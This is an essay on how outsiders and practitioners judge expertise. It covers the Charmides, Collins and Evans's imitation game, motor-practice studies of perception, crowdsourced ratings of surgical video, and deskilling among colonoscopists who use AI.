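All of this assumes that the checker has something to check quickly, such as a seating plan or a pair of factors. If the host's assistant reports that no seating plan exists, he has no plan to show her, but he can sometimes still convince her quickly. If four of the guests all refuse to sit with one another, they cannot fit at three tables, and she can see this from six entries on the list. But a plan may be impossible even without such a group, because of the way dozens of quarrels interact. Nobody knows whether there is always a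 short proof that a plan is impossible, and without one she may have to repeat his search or take his word for it.

Claims that something is the best of its kind are often hard to check. A salesman given a route through twenty towns can add up the distances to confirm that it is 1,900 kilometres long. To confirm that it is the shortest, he has to rule out all the other possible round trips, of which there are about 61 quadrillion. Some methods can rule out huge numbers of them at once, but understanding why those methods work takes more than addition.

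A single counterexample refuted the Jacobian conjecture for three variables, but Tao noted in July 2026 that the two-variable case was still open. If that case is true, no number of examples can prove it. Proving it would take an argument that covers every possible polynomial map, and someone would then have to check that argument.

In chess, too, checking a good move can take a lot of work. A player who claims to have a forced mate in three moves must have an answer to everything her opponent might do. If the opponent has thirty possible replies each time, a complete solution covers 900 lines of play. Anyone told only the first move has to work out the rest, which requires playing chess nearly as well as she does.

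Mathematicians leave out steps as well. Gödel's point about checking applies to a proof that spells out everything, but a published proof like that would be extremely long, so authors skip what they expect readers to fill in. They may write only "it is easy to see that", and a referee who cannot see why the step is true has to prove it herself. Any competent mathematician can fill a small gap, but to fill a large one she may need the same ideas the author had. She may also fail and be unable to tell whether the proof is wrong or merely too hard for her.

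## Whether an outsider can learn to judge a practice

A referee who cannot fill a gap in a proof can ask a colleague who works in that area, but she then has to decide whether the colleague knows the area well. Patients choosing a surgeon and jurors listening to an expert witness face the same difficulty, usually with far less knowledge of the subject. They might find a way to recognise experts without understanding their work, or learn enough of the field to judge the work themselves.

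### Only a doctor can test a doctor

In the *Charmides*, Plato has Socrates argue that only an expert can recognise another expert. His companion Critias thinks that temperance is a "science of science", which enables people to tell knowledge from ignorance in themselves and others. Critias expects rulers who have it to give every task to somebody who knows how to do it. Socrates asks how such a ruler would tell a real doctor from a man who only pretends to be one. His argument has roughly four steps:

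1. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge in being about health and disease, so one has to test a doctor on health and disease.
2. Testing him means finding out whether what he says about them is true and whether what he does about them is right.
3. Nobody can find out either of these things without the art of medicine.
4. Anyone who has the art of medicine is a doctor.

It follows that only a doctor can tell who is a doctor. Socrates thinks the same is true of every other art, so a craftsman can recognise only those who practise his own craft.

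The third step is the weakest. If a doctor says that a fever will break by Thursday, the patient's family can wait and see whether he was right. A woman who has had diabetes for thirty years can expose a fake doctor who confuses high blood sugar with low, even though she could not set a broken leg. She needs to catch only one serious enough mistake to do this, but she would have to check much more to be sure that a doctor was good. A clerk who knows no medicine can mark a medical examination if he has a list of the correct answers, though someone with medical knowledge had to write the list.

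In *The Argument from Benefit*, Tsouna (2022) accepts that laypeople may judge a physician's competence from experience. But she says Socrates and Critias are concerned with reliable judgments based on expertise, and thinks it may well be true that only fellow experts can make those. However, if a judgment counts only when it rests on medical expertise, the third step is true by definition. The argument then gives a ruler no reason to stop choosing doctors by how many of their patients recover.

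Tsouna points out that the argument is also awkward for Socrates, who believed he had no expertise in virtue yet cross-examined people who claimed to know about it. He could still catch them contradicting themselves. A patient can likewise notice that her doctor blamed her liver on Monday and ruled it out on Friday. But checking for contradictions doesn't expose a charlatan whose claims are consistent.

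### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, how many other experts agree with each, how people who assess experts rate the two, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Track records are the most direct answer to Plato. In Goldman's example, most people cannot tell beforehand whether an astronomer has predicted an eclipse correctly, but on the day anyone can look at the sky and see. Someone who sees an astronomer succeed many times has good reason to trust her next prediction, even without understanding how she makes it.

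The experts' arguments are harder to use. A layperson who cannot tell whether either expert's premises are true may still notice that one expert answers objections while the other changes the subject. This is some evidence for the first expert's view, but it favours people who think quickly, and a slow speaker may be right.

Counting the experts on each side can mislead too. If a hundred disciples repeat whatever their guru says, true or false, their agreement adds nothing to his word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but denies that opinions must be independent to add anything. Coady may be right, because if a disciple chose her teacher carefully and would have left one who talked nonsense, the fact that she stayed is some evidence that he doesn't, even though she now believes everything he tells her.

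Experts can also vouch for one another without any of them being reliable. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, warns that forensic scientists may certify each other's expertise and appear to agree although nobody has rigorously tested their discipline's assumptions. He describes an English murder trial in which a self-described ear-print expert was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left a mark on the victim's window. The judge told the jurors they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. After the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, the prosecution dropped the charges because the DNA in the mark was not the defendant's.

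The DNA result enabled people who knew nothing about ear prints to check an expert on them. In some fields there may be no such check. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018), calls a field a cognitive island if it takes expertise to evaluate its experts. This happens when non-experts have no test for expertise in the field, and the field is not linked to another that has one. Ear-print analysis isn't an island, because it is linked to DNA analysis, and medicine isn't one either, because people can see whether patients recover. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are plausible candidates. Lewis in effect treated poetry as an island when he argued that non-poets could not identify the poets whose verdicts they were supposed to trust.

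Nguyen thinks outsiders can sometimes find good advice in a subject that has no independent test of expertise, but that they can easily fall into what he calls a runaway echo chamber. Suppose a man with poor taste in verse picks a critic who praises the sentimental poems he already likes. The critic teaches him to like them even more, and he then uses this worse taste to choose the next critic. A patient who chose doctors this way would eventually notice that he was still ill, but the man may never get a comparable sign that he chose badly.

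### Learning a field by talking

Goldman's layperson remains a layperson, but the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans think that outsiders can gain some expertise without becoming practitioners. They call the ability to do the work of a specialist field contributory expertise, and mastery of the field's language interactional expertise. Practitioners normally have both, so in *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) call people who have only the language "special interactional experts". Their examples include some journalists, and coaches who have never played the sport they coach.

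The idea came partly from Collins's own experience. Collins (2016) explains in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that he has spent more than forty years among physicists who study gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as the collision of two black holes. In the ten years from the mid-1990s he attended most of the field's conferences and continually exchanged emails with its members. By the late 1990s he could discuss the physics fluently with them, although he had never built any apparatus, done any calculations or helped to write a physics paper.

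Collins and Evans insist that people can't acquire this fluency by reading. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking his early claims to have detected gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider it would have looked like any other scientific paper, but specialists ignored it. An outsider had to spend time with them to know which papers they took seriously.

Collins explains why an outsider can learn so much from talk alone. No physicist does all the work of detecting gravitational waves. Someone who designs the suspension for a mirror has to coordinate with people who analyse data, and learns about their work mainly by talking to them. A newcomer to the field will likewise practise only one or two of its specialities. An outsider who talks to everyone is therefore not much worse off than the newcomer, because he lacks only practice in those one or two.

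If this is right, Collins could question a physicist about physics without being a physicist, whereas Socrates thought only a doctor could question a doctor about medicine. Collins also claims that interactional expertise lets people make sound technical judgments. He says that managers of large projects rely on it, and so do scientists who review each other's papers, since reviewers have rarely done the particular kind of work they are reviewing.

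### The imitation game

To test for this fluency, Collins and Evans adapted a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman and a judge tries to find him out by asking written questions. The mathematician Alan Turing had based his famous test for machine intelligence on the same game. In the basic version that Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017) describe in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, there are three players, and a game takes about an hour:

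1. The judge and one other player belong to the group under study. The third player, the pretender, does not.
2. The judge makes up questions about experiences that seem peculiar to the group, usually six to eight of them, and sends each one to both players without knowing who is who.
3. The real member answers naturally, while the pretender answers as a member would.
4. The judge compares the answers, names the pretender, and says how confident the verdict is and what it rests on.

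Over many games, the researchers calculate a pass rate:

pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses

The pass rate is 0% if judges always identify the pretender and 100% if they are wrong as often as they are right. "Don't know" counts as neither right nor wrong, so if 60 judges guess right, 30 guess wrong and 10 don't know, the pass rate is 70%.

Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and Hall reported the first experiments in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006). Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, so the researchers expected them to pass as people with normal colour vision, and they did. Judges with normal colour vision did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart, which means a pass rate of about 100%. People with normal colour vision rarely hear colour-blind people discuss what they see, and they were worse at passing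 as colour-blind.

The researchers later found the same pattern with blind people, who scored 86% when they pretended to be sighted, while sighted people who pretended to be blind scored 13%. If these are pass rates as defined above and every judge made a guess, the sighted judges identified the blind pretender 57% of the time, and the blind judges identified the sighted pretender more than 93% of the time. These experiments involved few people, but the difference is very large.

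Collins also played the game, posing as a gravitational-wave physicist. A physicist in the field wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered by email through an intermediary. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which, and two thought Collins was the physicist. Evans, who knew a lot about the subject but had not spent years with the physicists, also took the test and failed.

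This is suggestive but thin evidence about Collins. All nine judges read answers to the same seven questions, so one lucky choice of questions could have affected every verdict. Only two judges committed themselves to an answer, and two people guessing blindly will both be wrong one time in four. The conditions also helped Collins. The questioner could not ask about mathematics or personal matters, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

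The judge's skill also affects the result. Ribeiro, who had worked on the colour-blindness experiments, and a colleague, Lima, raised this point in a 2016 critique. Colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly believe they tell traffic lights apart by position, so they can use a question about traffic lights to catch a pretender. Judges with normal vision may not know which of their own experiences are distinctive, and may ask questions that anyone could answer. In their reply, *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) agree that the judge matters, but say that a pretender still needs to know a great deal to give plausible answers. That is true if the questions are hard, but a pretender who passes by answering easy ones may know very little.

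### The physicist from another field

*Spot the physicist* (Physics World, 2008), a physicist's review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, sharply criticizes the ban on mathematics. Collins and Evans had argued that physicists are not doing mathematics when they referee papers or judge grant proposals, and that many never need it at all. The reviewer reports asking an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer concludes that a physicist from a different field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who had passed the imitation game, because experience of doing calculations, handling data and getting equipment to work would count for more than knowing what specialists talk about.

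Collins and a physicist from another field would probably catch different mistakes. Suppose a paper contains an error in its calculation of how often random noise would produce a signal as large as the one it reports. A physicist who works on magnets could redo the calculation and find the error, even if she had never been to a conference on gravitational waves. Collins would be more likely to know that two other groups had tried the same method and quietly given it up. The reviewer seems right about refereeing, because a referee has to check the calculation but can ask an editor or a colleague about the history.

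The visiting physicist brings what Collins and Evans call referred expertise, which is expertise from one field applied in another. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) say that applying technical knowledge successfully in a new field requires interactional expertise in that field. This would explain why the visitor should talk to the specialists before she referees their papers, but it does not suggest that talking to them would be enough without her physics.

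They also admit they have not settled how to classify peer reviewers and literary critics. They regard reviewers as primarily interactional experts, yet reviewers clearly contribute to the field. This weakens Collins's appeal to peer review. A typical reviewer has not done the exact experiment in the paper but has spent years doing similar ones. Scientists' ability to review each other's work is therefore poor evidence of what someone could judge after only talking with scientists.

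### Whether talk can replace practice

Collins and Evans defend a bolder claim, which they call the strong interactional hypothesis, that a person with the fullest interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test of language alone. To illustrate, Collins imagines someone who has been blind and in a wheelchair since birth and has never been near a tennis court. He suggests that by talking with tennis players for long enough, this person could in principle come to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player.

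Several philosophers think this underestimates the body. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, argue that Collins misunderstands embodiment. Much of the dispute concerns Oliver Sacks's patient Madeleine, who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins concludes from her case that a person can learn a language without sharing most of the activities it describes. Selinger and Dreyfus reply that she still had a body with a front and a back, which gave her a basis for understanding how other people move. Collins answers that beings who never played tennis or sat down could not develop a language for talking about tennis or chairs, but that one person can learn it from people who do these things.

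Ribeiro and Lima argue that how well people understand a practice depends on how closely they have been involved in it. They distinguish between people who have only talked about it, people who have also seen it, and people who have done it. They also say that there is no documented case of anyone acquiring interactional expertise by talk alone. Collins himself visited the laboratories. Collins and Evans grant that seeing a practice helps people learn its language, but deny that it is necessary. Ribeiro had found that people who took more part in a practice understood it better, but such people usually talk more with practitioners too, so the finding does not show whether the participation or the talk made the difference.

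Collins says he learned little physics from visiting the detectors and looking at concrete covers and steel tubes. He remembers one exception, at a detector in Tokyo called TAMA. A physicist there told him that stray light bouncing off the inside of the tube could not be causing the machine's unexplained noise, because knocking or shaking the tube did not affect the output. Collins later repeated this to Gary Sanders, the project manager of LIGO, a much larger American detector. Sanders had believed that stray light was the problem, but he changed his mind. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself, and thinks it makes no difference. The story shows that evidence can be passed on by word of mouth. But Sanders was a physicist, and he may have needed his training to see why the shaking mattered.

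Collins and Evans rely most on the blind players, who can hardly have learned about sight by watching. One judge asked how accurately people can see whether a tennis ball has touched the line or landed a millimetre or a centimetre out. A blind player answered that tennis players are often badly placed to see this, and that even a line judge could not detect a miss of one millimetre. The blind players had lost their sight in early childhood, so they were not quite the people the hypothesis describes, though the judges were told to ask only about adult life.

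The answer about the tennis ball is good, and it supports the claim that blind people can learn to talk about seeing. But the person who gave it could not have watched a ball land and called it in or out. Whether athletes judge a movement better because they have made it themselves is a separate question, and experiments with athletes can address it more directly than a test of conversation can.

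### Outsiders who do not sound like experts

In *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) object that the imitation game favours people who already resemble the experts. Collins has a doctorate and works at a university, like the physicists he imitated. Plaisance and Kennedy contrast him with the American AIDS activists who taught themselves the language of medical research. The researchers assumed they had to show a drug was safe before doctors could prescribe it. The activists pointed out that patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment might reasonably prefer a drug with bad side effects to nothing, and the researchers changed how they ran some trials.

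Plaisance and Kennedy think the activists would probably have failed an imitation game, because they spoke differently from the researchers and openly criticized them. Yet the activists' criticism was valuable partly because they had not absorbed the researchers' assumptions. Plaisance and Kennedy would therefore ask whether an outsider can have interesting and fruitful exchanges with the experts, rather than whether the outsider could pass as one of them.

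Collins and Evans reply that people who claim interactional expertise should ask themselves whether they could pass an ideal game, with questions only about technical substance and no clues from accent or background. They say they never required anyone to pass a real game. They worry that a looser standard would admit people who merely feel strongly about a subject, such as the parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents had a great deal at stake and had often read widely, but they could not tell which scientific papers the specialists regarded as credible.

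This worry is reasonable, though being able to have a fruitful exchange is a stricter requirement than feeling strongly. The activists' case also shows that someone can assess part of a practice well and still not pass as a practitioner. The activists had an advantage in judging which of the trials' risks were worth taking, because they would have to take them, but this didn't help them judge whether a drug reduced the amount of virus in the blood.

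### From passing to judging

Mastering the language of a practice doesn't always bring evaluative competence in it, either. A colour-blind man who passes as having normal vision can explain why a red tie clashes with an orange shirt, but if someone hands him two samples of paint, he may be unable to tell whether they match. Collins's imaginary tennis expert might explain very well what makes a backhand good, yet have no way of telling whether the one just played was any good. The paralysed woman who had spent her life watching gymnastics was better placed, because she could see the somersaults she judged. Even Collins says that he doesn't understand most of the displays in a detector's control room, so he could hardly tell from them whether the machine was running well.

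Fluency should help more when the thing being judged is a verbal argument. In 2000 Collins argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, about whether it was too early to build detectors with four-kilometre arms. Barish said that a prototype with forty-metre arms had already reduced the noise to roughly the required level, and that making the arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining improvement needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of strengthening the laser beam that the large detectors would need. It had not. He then asked whether power recycling might introduce new kinds of noise. Barish said "Of course", but argued that these would be technical problems that hard work could solve, not fundamental ones.

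Collins had found a real gap in the argument, which most people who had only read about LIGO would have missed. That is some evidence that he could assess physicists' reasoning, although he was drawing on the doubts of a physicist who had worked on the project. It is less clear that he could tell how much the gap mattered. Upgraded LIGO detectors recorded gravitational waves in 2015, so whatever noise appeared did not prevent detection. According to Collins and Evans, Collins accepted that the decision was Barish's, who would have to take responsibility for it. Collins later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself and ended up in another argument with the physicists. He and Evans describe this attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

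A fluent outsider may also give correct verdicts without assessing the work. Someone who had spent ten years with the physicists would know that they dismissed Weber's 1996 paper, and could dismiss it too without looking for a mistake in it. Physicists also rely partly on such knowledge. Collins and colleagues list criteria that gravitational-wave scientists have used to judge a colleague's results, including the experimenter's honesty, previous failures, university and even nationality. Like the diner who chose sauces by the colour of the bowl, a person who judges by reputation may be right as long as reputation matches quality.

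Knowing what specialists think is still useful. Around 2000, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa justified withholding HIV drugs by pointing to a scientific controversy about their safety. Weinel argues that there was no genuine controversy among specialists by then, and that a social scientist who knew the field could have told the government so. One can judge the state of a debate without being able to tell from the data whether a drug is safe.

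Researchers can't easily separate these abilities through conversation, but they could with a different experiment. They could insert a serious error into half of a hundred new papers on gravitational waves, then ask specialists, physicists from other fields, and sociologists who had passed the imitation game which papers were sound. The papers would be ones that nobody in the field had discussed yet, so no reader could rely on the field's gossip. If the sociologists accepted faulty papers as often as sound ones, they would have learned to talk like physicists but not to judge physics. If their hit rates and false-alarm rates were as good as the specialists', it would be hard to deny that they had learned to judge physics by talking about it.

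## Whether judges need practice of their own

Suppose a diver competed for fifteen years, ruined her back and can no longer dive. She now judges competitions, and her scores are as accurate as anyone's. If the ability to judge dives consisted partly in the ability to perform them, as Ryle thought, her injury should have made her a worse judge. The exception would be if, as Noë would say, she still has the ability to dive but cannot use it.

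Her case is easier to explain if the dependence is developmental, meaning that people acquire or keep the ability to judge through practice. Someone may need a teacher to learn Latin, but does not forget it when the teacher dies. Similarly, the diver may have had to dive to learn what a clean entry looks like, but may no longer need to dive to recognize one. But people who stop reading Latin get rusty, and a judge who stops diving might too.

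### Players and watchers

In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed films of free throws to ten players from the Italian professional league, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten students who had never played. Half of the shots went in. Each film stopped at one of ten points, from 426 to 1,623 milliseconds after it began, and the viewer pressed a key for "in", "out" or "I don't know".

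The players answered correctly 66.7% of the time, the watchers 43.8% and the novices 40.4%. The watchers and novices scored below the 50% expected from always guessing "in" or "out" because "I don't know" did not count as correct. The last two columns of the table follow from the percentages of correct and wrong answers.

| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Share of "in" and "out" answers that were correct |
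|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Watchers | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The novices' 80% overstates their skill, because they tended to wait until they could see the ball in flight. The watchers were more willing to answer early and were often wrong.

The players did better than the novices even in the shortest films, and better than the watchers in films that ended at 639 and 710 milliseconds. The ball did not leave the shooter's hand until 781 milliseconds, so the players must have got their information from the shooter's body. Since the watchers saw about as much basketball each week as the players did, Aglioti and colleagues concluded that watching without playing is not enough to reach the players' level.

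That conclusion is plausible, but the players differed from the watchers in other ways. During a game, a player under the basket has to guess whether a shot will miss so that he can get into position for the rebound, and he finds out within a second whether he was right. He therefore gets a lot of practice at predicting shots, which a journalist doesn't need to do. People who are good at reading other people's movements may also be more likely to become professionals.

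The coaches complicate the comparison further because they had stopped playing about nine years earlier on average, so half of the "watchers" were former players. If the ability to read a shot lasted after retirement, the coaches should have done better than the journalists, but Aglioti and colleagues report only the two groups' combined result, which was hardly better than the novices'. The coaches' ability may have faded, or they may never have played as well as the professionals.

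Predicting whether a shot will go in is also different from assessing its form. A coach may see that a player's elbow sticks out but still expect the shot to go in, because the player has learned to compensate. The experiment would measure the coach's prediction but not whether he noticed the elbow.

In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues stimulated the part of the viewers' brains that controls movement and measured the response in their hand and forearm muscles. When the film stopped as the ball left the hand, the muscle that moves the little finger responded more strongly to misses than to hits, but only in the players. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only difference the researchers could measure between hits and misses. This suggests that the players were in some sense performing the shot themselves as they watched.

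However, Abreu, Macaluso and colleagues (2012), in *Action anticipation beyond the action observation network*, scanned the brains of players and novices as they predicted free throws. The network that researchers usually associate with this kind of inner imitation was about as active in the novices as in the players. An area that responds to the sight of bodies was more active in the players, so some of their advantage may come from seeing the shooter better.

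### Learning a movement blindfolded

Researchers can test whether practice alone improves judgment by having people practice a movement without seeing it. In *Nonvisual motor training influences biological motion perception* (Casile and Giese, 2006), blindfolded volunteers learned an unfamiliar way of coordinating their upper bodies from spoken instructions and touch. Before and after the training, they watched points of light trace several ways of walking, one of which matched the movement they had learned.

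After training to make the movement, participants were better at recognising the pattern that matched it, but not the other patterns. Those who had learned to make the movement most accurately also tended to recognise it best. None of the participants had seen the movement during training, so practice at watching it cannot explain the improvement.

Unenaka, Ikudome and colleagues (2018) mention a similar result for darts in *Concurrent Imitative Movement During Action Observation Facilitates Accuracy of Outcome Prediction*. People who practised throwing darts without seeing their own arms or where the darts went became better at predicting the outcome of other people's throws.

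These results are good evidence that practice can help people learn to recognise and predict movements. They don't show that practice is necessary, since the volunteers might have learned just as much by watching. They also don't show that practice helps people tell a good performance from a poor one, because Casile and Giese tested only whether people could identify the movement.

Unenaka and colleagues also tested whether people use their own ability to move while watching someone else move. Twelve university basketball players and twelve students with no special training predicted whether free throws would fall short, go in or go too far. In some rounds they had to flick their wrists as they watched. The players became less accurate when they flicked their wrists as hard as they could or as if taking their own shot, but the students became more accurate when they imitated the shooter's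 wrist.

If a player's predictions depend on preparing the same movement himself, it makes sense that making a different movement would interfere. But the interference shows only how these players made their predictions, and there may be other ways to make them. A child who counts on her fingers will make mistakes if she has to hold a cup, but other people can count in their heads.

### People who have never made the movement

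Evidence from people who could never perform an action bears more directly on constitutive dependence. Some psychologists have argued that people can understand an action efficiently only by covertly imitating it, that is, by preparing the same movement without carrying it out. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) tested this in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, with people born with very short arms or none, who therefore could not imitate ordinary arm movements. These people perceived, anticipated, predicted, understood and remembered arm movements as efficiently as other people across eight experiments, although there were some differences between individuals.

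In one of the experiments, participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar and cutting with scissors. The first clip of each action lasted a third of a second, and the clips then got longer, so the researchers could measure how much of the action a viewer had to see before naming it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) added more participants in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*. The eight people born with very short arms or none typically needed 4.3 clips to name an action, and 27 people with ordinary arms needed 4.7.

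The results differed when the researchers replaced the actor with twelve moving points of light. People with ordinary arms typically recognised 14 of 20 arm actions, and people born with very short arms or none recognised 10. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same actions in ordinary video. In 2016 Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded that vision alone was enough even for the points of light, based on two participants who did well. They now think covert imitation helps when an action is hard to see, perhaps because it lets people keep an unfamiliar posture in mind a little longer.

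This is the strongest experimental evidence against constitutive dependence. If being able to make an arm movement were part of understanding it, people who had never been able to make one should have had trouble with ordinary videos too. Three of the eight participants had no arms at all. A defender of Ryle could raise doubts only about the others, some of whom had limited use of their arms and one of whom had typical hands a few centimetres below the shoulders.

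The defender could also say that someone who cuts paper with scissors held between her toes knows how to use scissors, so she has some of the skill she is watching. That is a fair point about scissors, but it explains less convincingly how she can follow the movement of an elbow.

However, recognising that somebody is playing the guitar is much easier than judging how well he plays. Most of the people with ordinary arms presumably couldn't play the guitar either, yet they had no difficulty recognising it. The paralysed woman who had watched gymnastics all her life could find the fault in a somersault, which is harder than the tasks in these experiments. The experiments make it more likely that someone like her could exist, but they do not show that she could score a routine.

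Another objection is that people who cannot make a movement may compensate by developing unusually good visual skills. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* raises this possibility about people born with facial paralysis, some of whom recognise expressions normally. Constitutive dependence would still be false, because these people would be judging movements they could not make. But other people might then rely on their own movements much more than these participants do.

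There is also evidence on the other side. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) asked people whether pictures showed left or right hands. People born with only one hand made more errors than two-handed people, but people who had lost a hand to amputation did not show this pattern. Like the retired diver, the amputees once had the ability and seem to have kept the judgment that came with it. This fits developmental dependence well. But people born with one hand have also never seen a second hand of their own, so their errors may be due to a lack of visual experience rather than a lack of practice.

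### Gymnastics judges

Gymnastics judges assess quality, which participants in the experiments with films and points of light were not asked to do. In a video test, 58 judges rated 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. The judges who could do the skill themselves made better decisions than those who could not.

A later experiment, reported in *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges*, did not find this advantage. Judges who could perform the skill did no better than those who couldn't, but judges with a higher licence did better than those with a lower one. Judges with higher licences also looked more often at the gymnast, especially the head and arms. Those who could do the skill looked in similar places but paid more attention to the feet. Doing the skill may therefore have taught them where to look without improving their scoring.

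Even the advantage in the balance-beam test may not have come from doing the skill. Someone who can do a difficult move on the beam has probably spent thousands of hours in a gym, where she also watched other gymnasts fall and heard coaches explain why. A fairer test would compare her with judges who had spent as long in the gym without training as gymnasts.

### Lay crowds and surgeons

Researchers in surgery have asked people with no surgical experience to rate surgeons' skill. Surgeons in training need feedback, but experienced surgeons have little time to watch their videos. So researchers posted the videos online and paid members of the public to score them on the same forms the experts used.

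Early results for lay raters were encouraging. In *Crowd sourced assessment of technical skill*, 49 surgeons did two practice tasks with a surgical robot, and 30 lay raters and three experts scored each video. The lay raters' average scores agreed with the experts'. In the similarly titled *Crowd sourced assessment of technical skills*, twelve surgeons closed the bladders of live pigs. Fifty lay raters scored each video for 75 cents apiece and finished in less than five hours, while seven surgeons took fourteen days to do the scoring.

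An average of 30 scores can be accurate even if most of the raters are poor judges. If each rater's score is typically off by about three points and the errors are independent, the average will typically be off by about 3/√30, or roughly half a point. Agreement between a crowd and the experts therefore doesn't show that any one layperson can judge surgery. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the raters share. If everybody gives fast surgeons two points too many, those surgeons' average scores will be two points too high.

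Speed and smoothness probably explain much of the agreement. Anyone can see when a surgeon keeps dropping the needle. But a lay rater who judges by smoothness will give a high score to a surgeon who smoothly cuts the wrong duct. This limitation should matter more in complicated operations, where a viewer has to know the anatomy to see what the surgeon is doing.

*Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* concerns one such operation, the removal of part or all of the gullet through small cuts. The lay raters first watched a training video that compared a skilled surgeon with an unskilled one. The experts had each done at least 120 of these operations. Agreement between the two groups was poor, and the researchers concluded that the operation was probably too difficult for laypeople to assess. They had also expected the scores to match other signs of skill,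 such as the surgical team's experience and how much blood the patient lost, but they found too few of these matches, even in the experts' scores.

Disagreement among experts makes some results hard to interpret. In *Crowdsourced assessment of ureteroscopy with laser lithotripsy video feed does not correlate*, 487 lay raters and five experts scored 30 videos of surgeons breaking up kidney stones with a laser. The crowd's scores mostly did not correlate with the experts', and the crowd tended to give lower scores to more senior trainees. But the experts barely agreed with one another on overall scores, so the crowd had no consistent expert opinion to match.

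Experts sometimes agree more closely than this. In *Crowdsourced Assessment of Surgical Skill Proficiency in Cataract Surgery*, five experts who were not told the surgeons' experience gave similar scores, and could tell from the videos how much training each surgeon had. But in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, one of the two experienced surgeons tended to give scores several points lower than the other did. The researchers also say they do not know whether the lay raters understood what they were rating.

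Seeing good technique in a video may not help experts predict the patient's outcome, either. *Bariatric Surgeons Are Unable to Predict Complications Based on Surgical Video* (DuCoin, 2025) summarises a study in which specialists watched a weight-loss operation and could not tell which patients would have complications. An expert could still be right that the stitching was neat, since some complications have causes that the video does not show.

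Where experts clearly judge better than a crowd, these studies don't show that their experience of operating is the reason. The experts have also studied anatomy, watched colleagues and learned what became of their patients. Experienced operating-theatre nurses have much of this knowledge but have never done the operation. If such nurses judged operations as well as surgeons do, practice at operating would not be necessary for judging it.

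### Whether judgment fades

Even if practice helps people learn to judge, they may not need to keep practising. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., who had increasing difficulty carrying out actions because of a disease that damaged brain areas controlling movement. Over three years, J.R. continued to recognise other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people did. Some other patients with damage to these areas have trouble recognising actions, but their damage usually extends to other parts of the brain. J.R.'s case suggests that difficulty performing actions need not impair recognition, though three years is a short time and familiar actions are easy to recognise.

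People who stop doing a job usually stop judging that kind of work too, so it can be hard to tell which loss affects their judgment. A retired diver who sits on a jury every weekend keeps judging without diving. A young diver whose coach points out every mistake dives often but may rarely have to find a fault herself. If the retired diver's judgment stayed sharp while the young diver's hardly improved, that would suggest that judges mainly need practice at judging. AI tools now create similar differences between workers, because some tools take over the judging and others the doing.

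### Colonoscopists who work with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The AI takes over part of the judging, but the doctor still has to steer the camera and remove the growths.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4%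 of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The detection rate can fall because doctors overlook more adenomas or because fewer patients have any. It is not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctors missed. The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

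Other changes are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, and the clinics used the time to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it before. One would expect this if the doctors were rushed or the patients had fewer adenomas, though doctors who had become less attentive might also do worse with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

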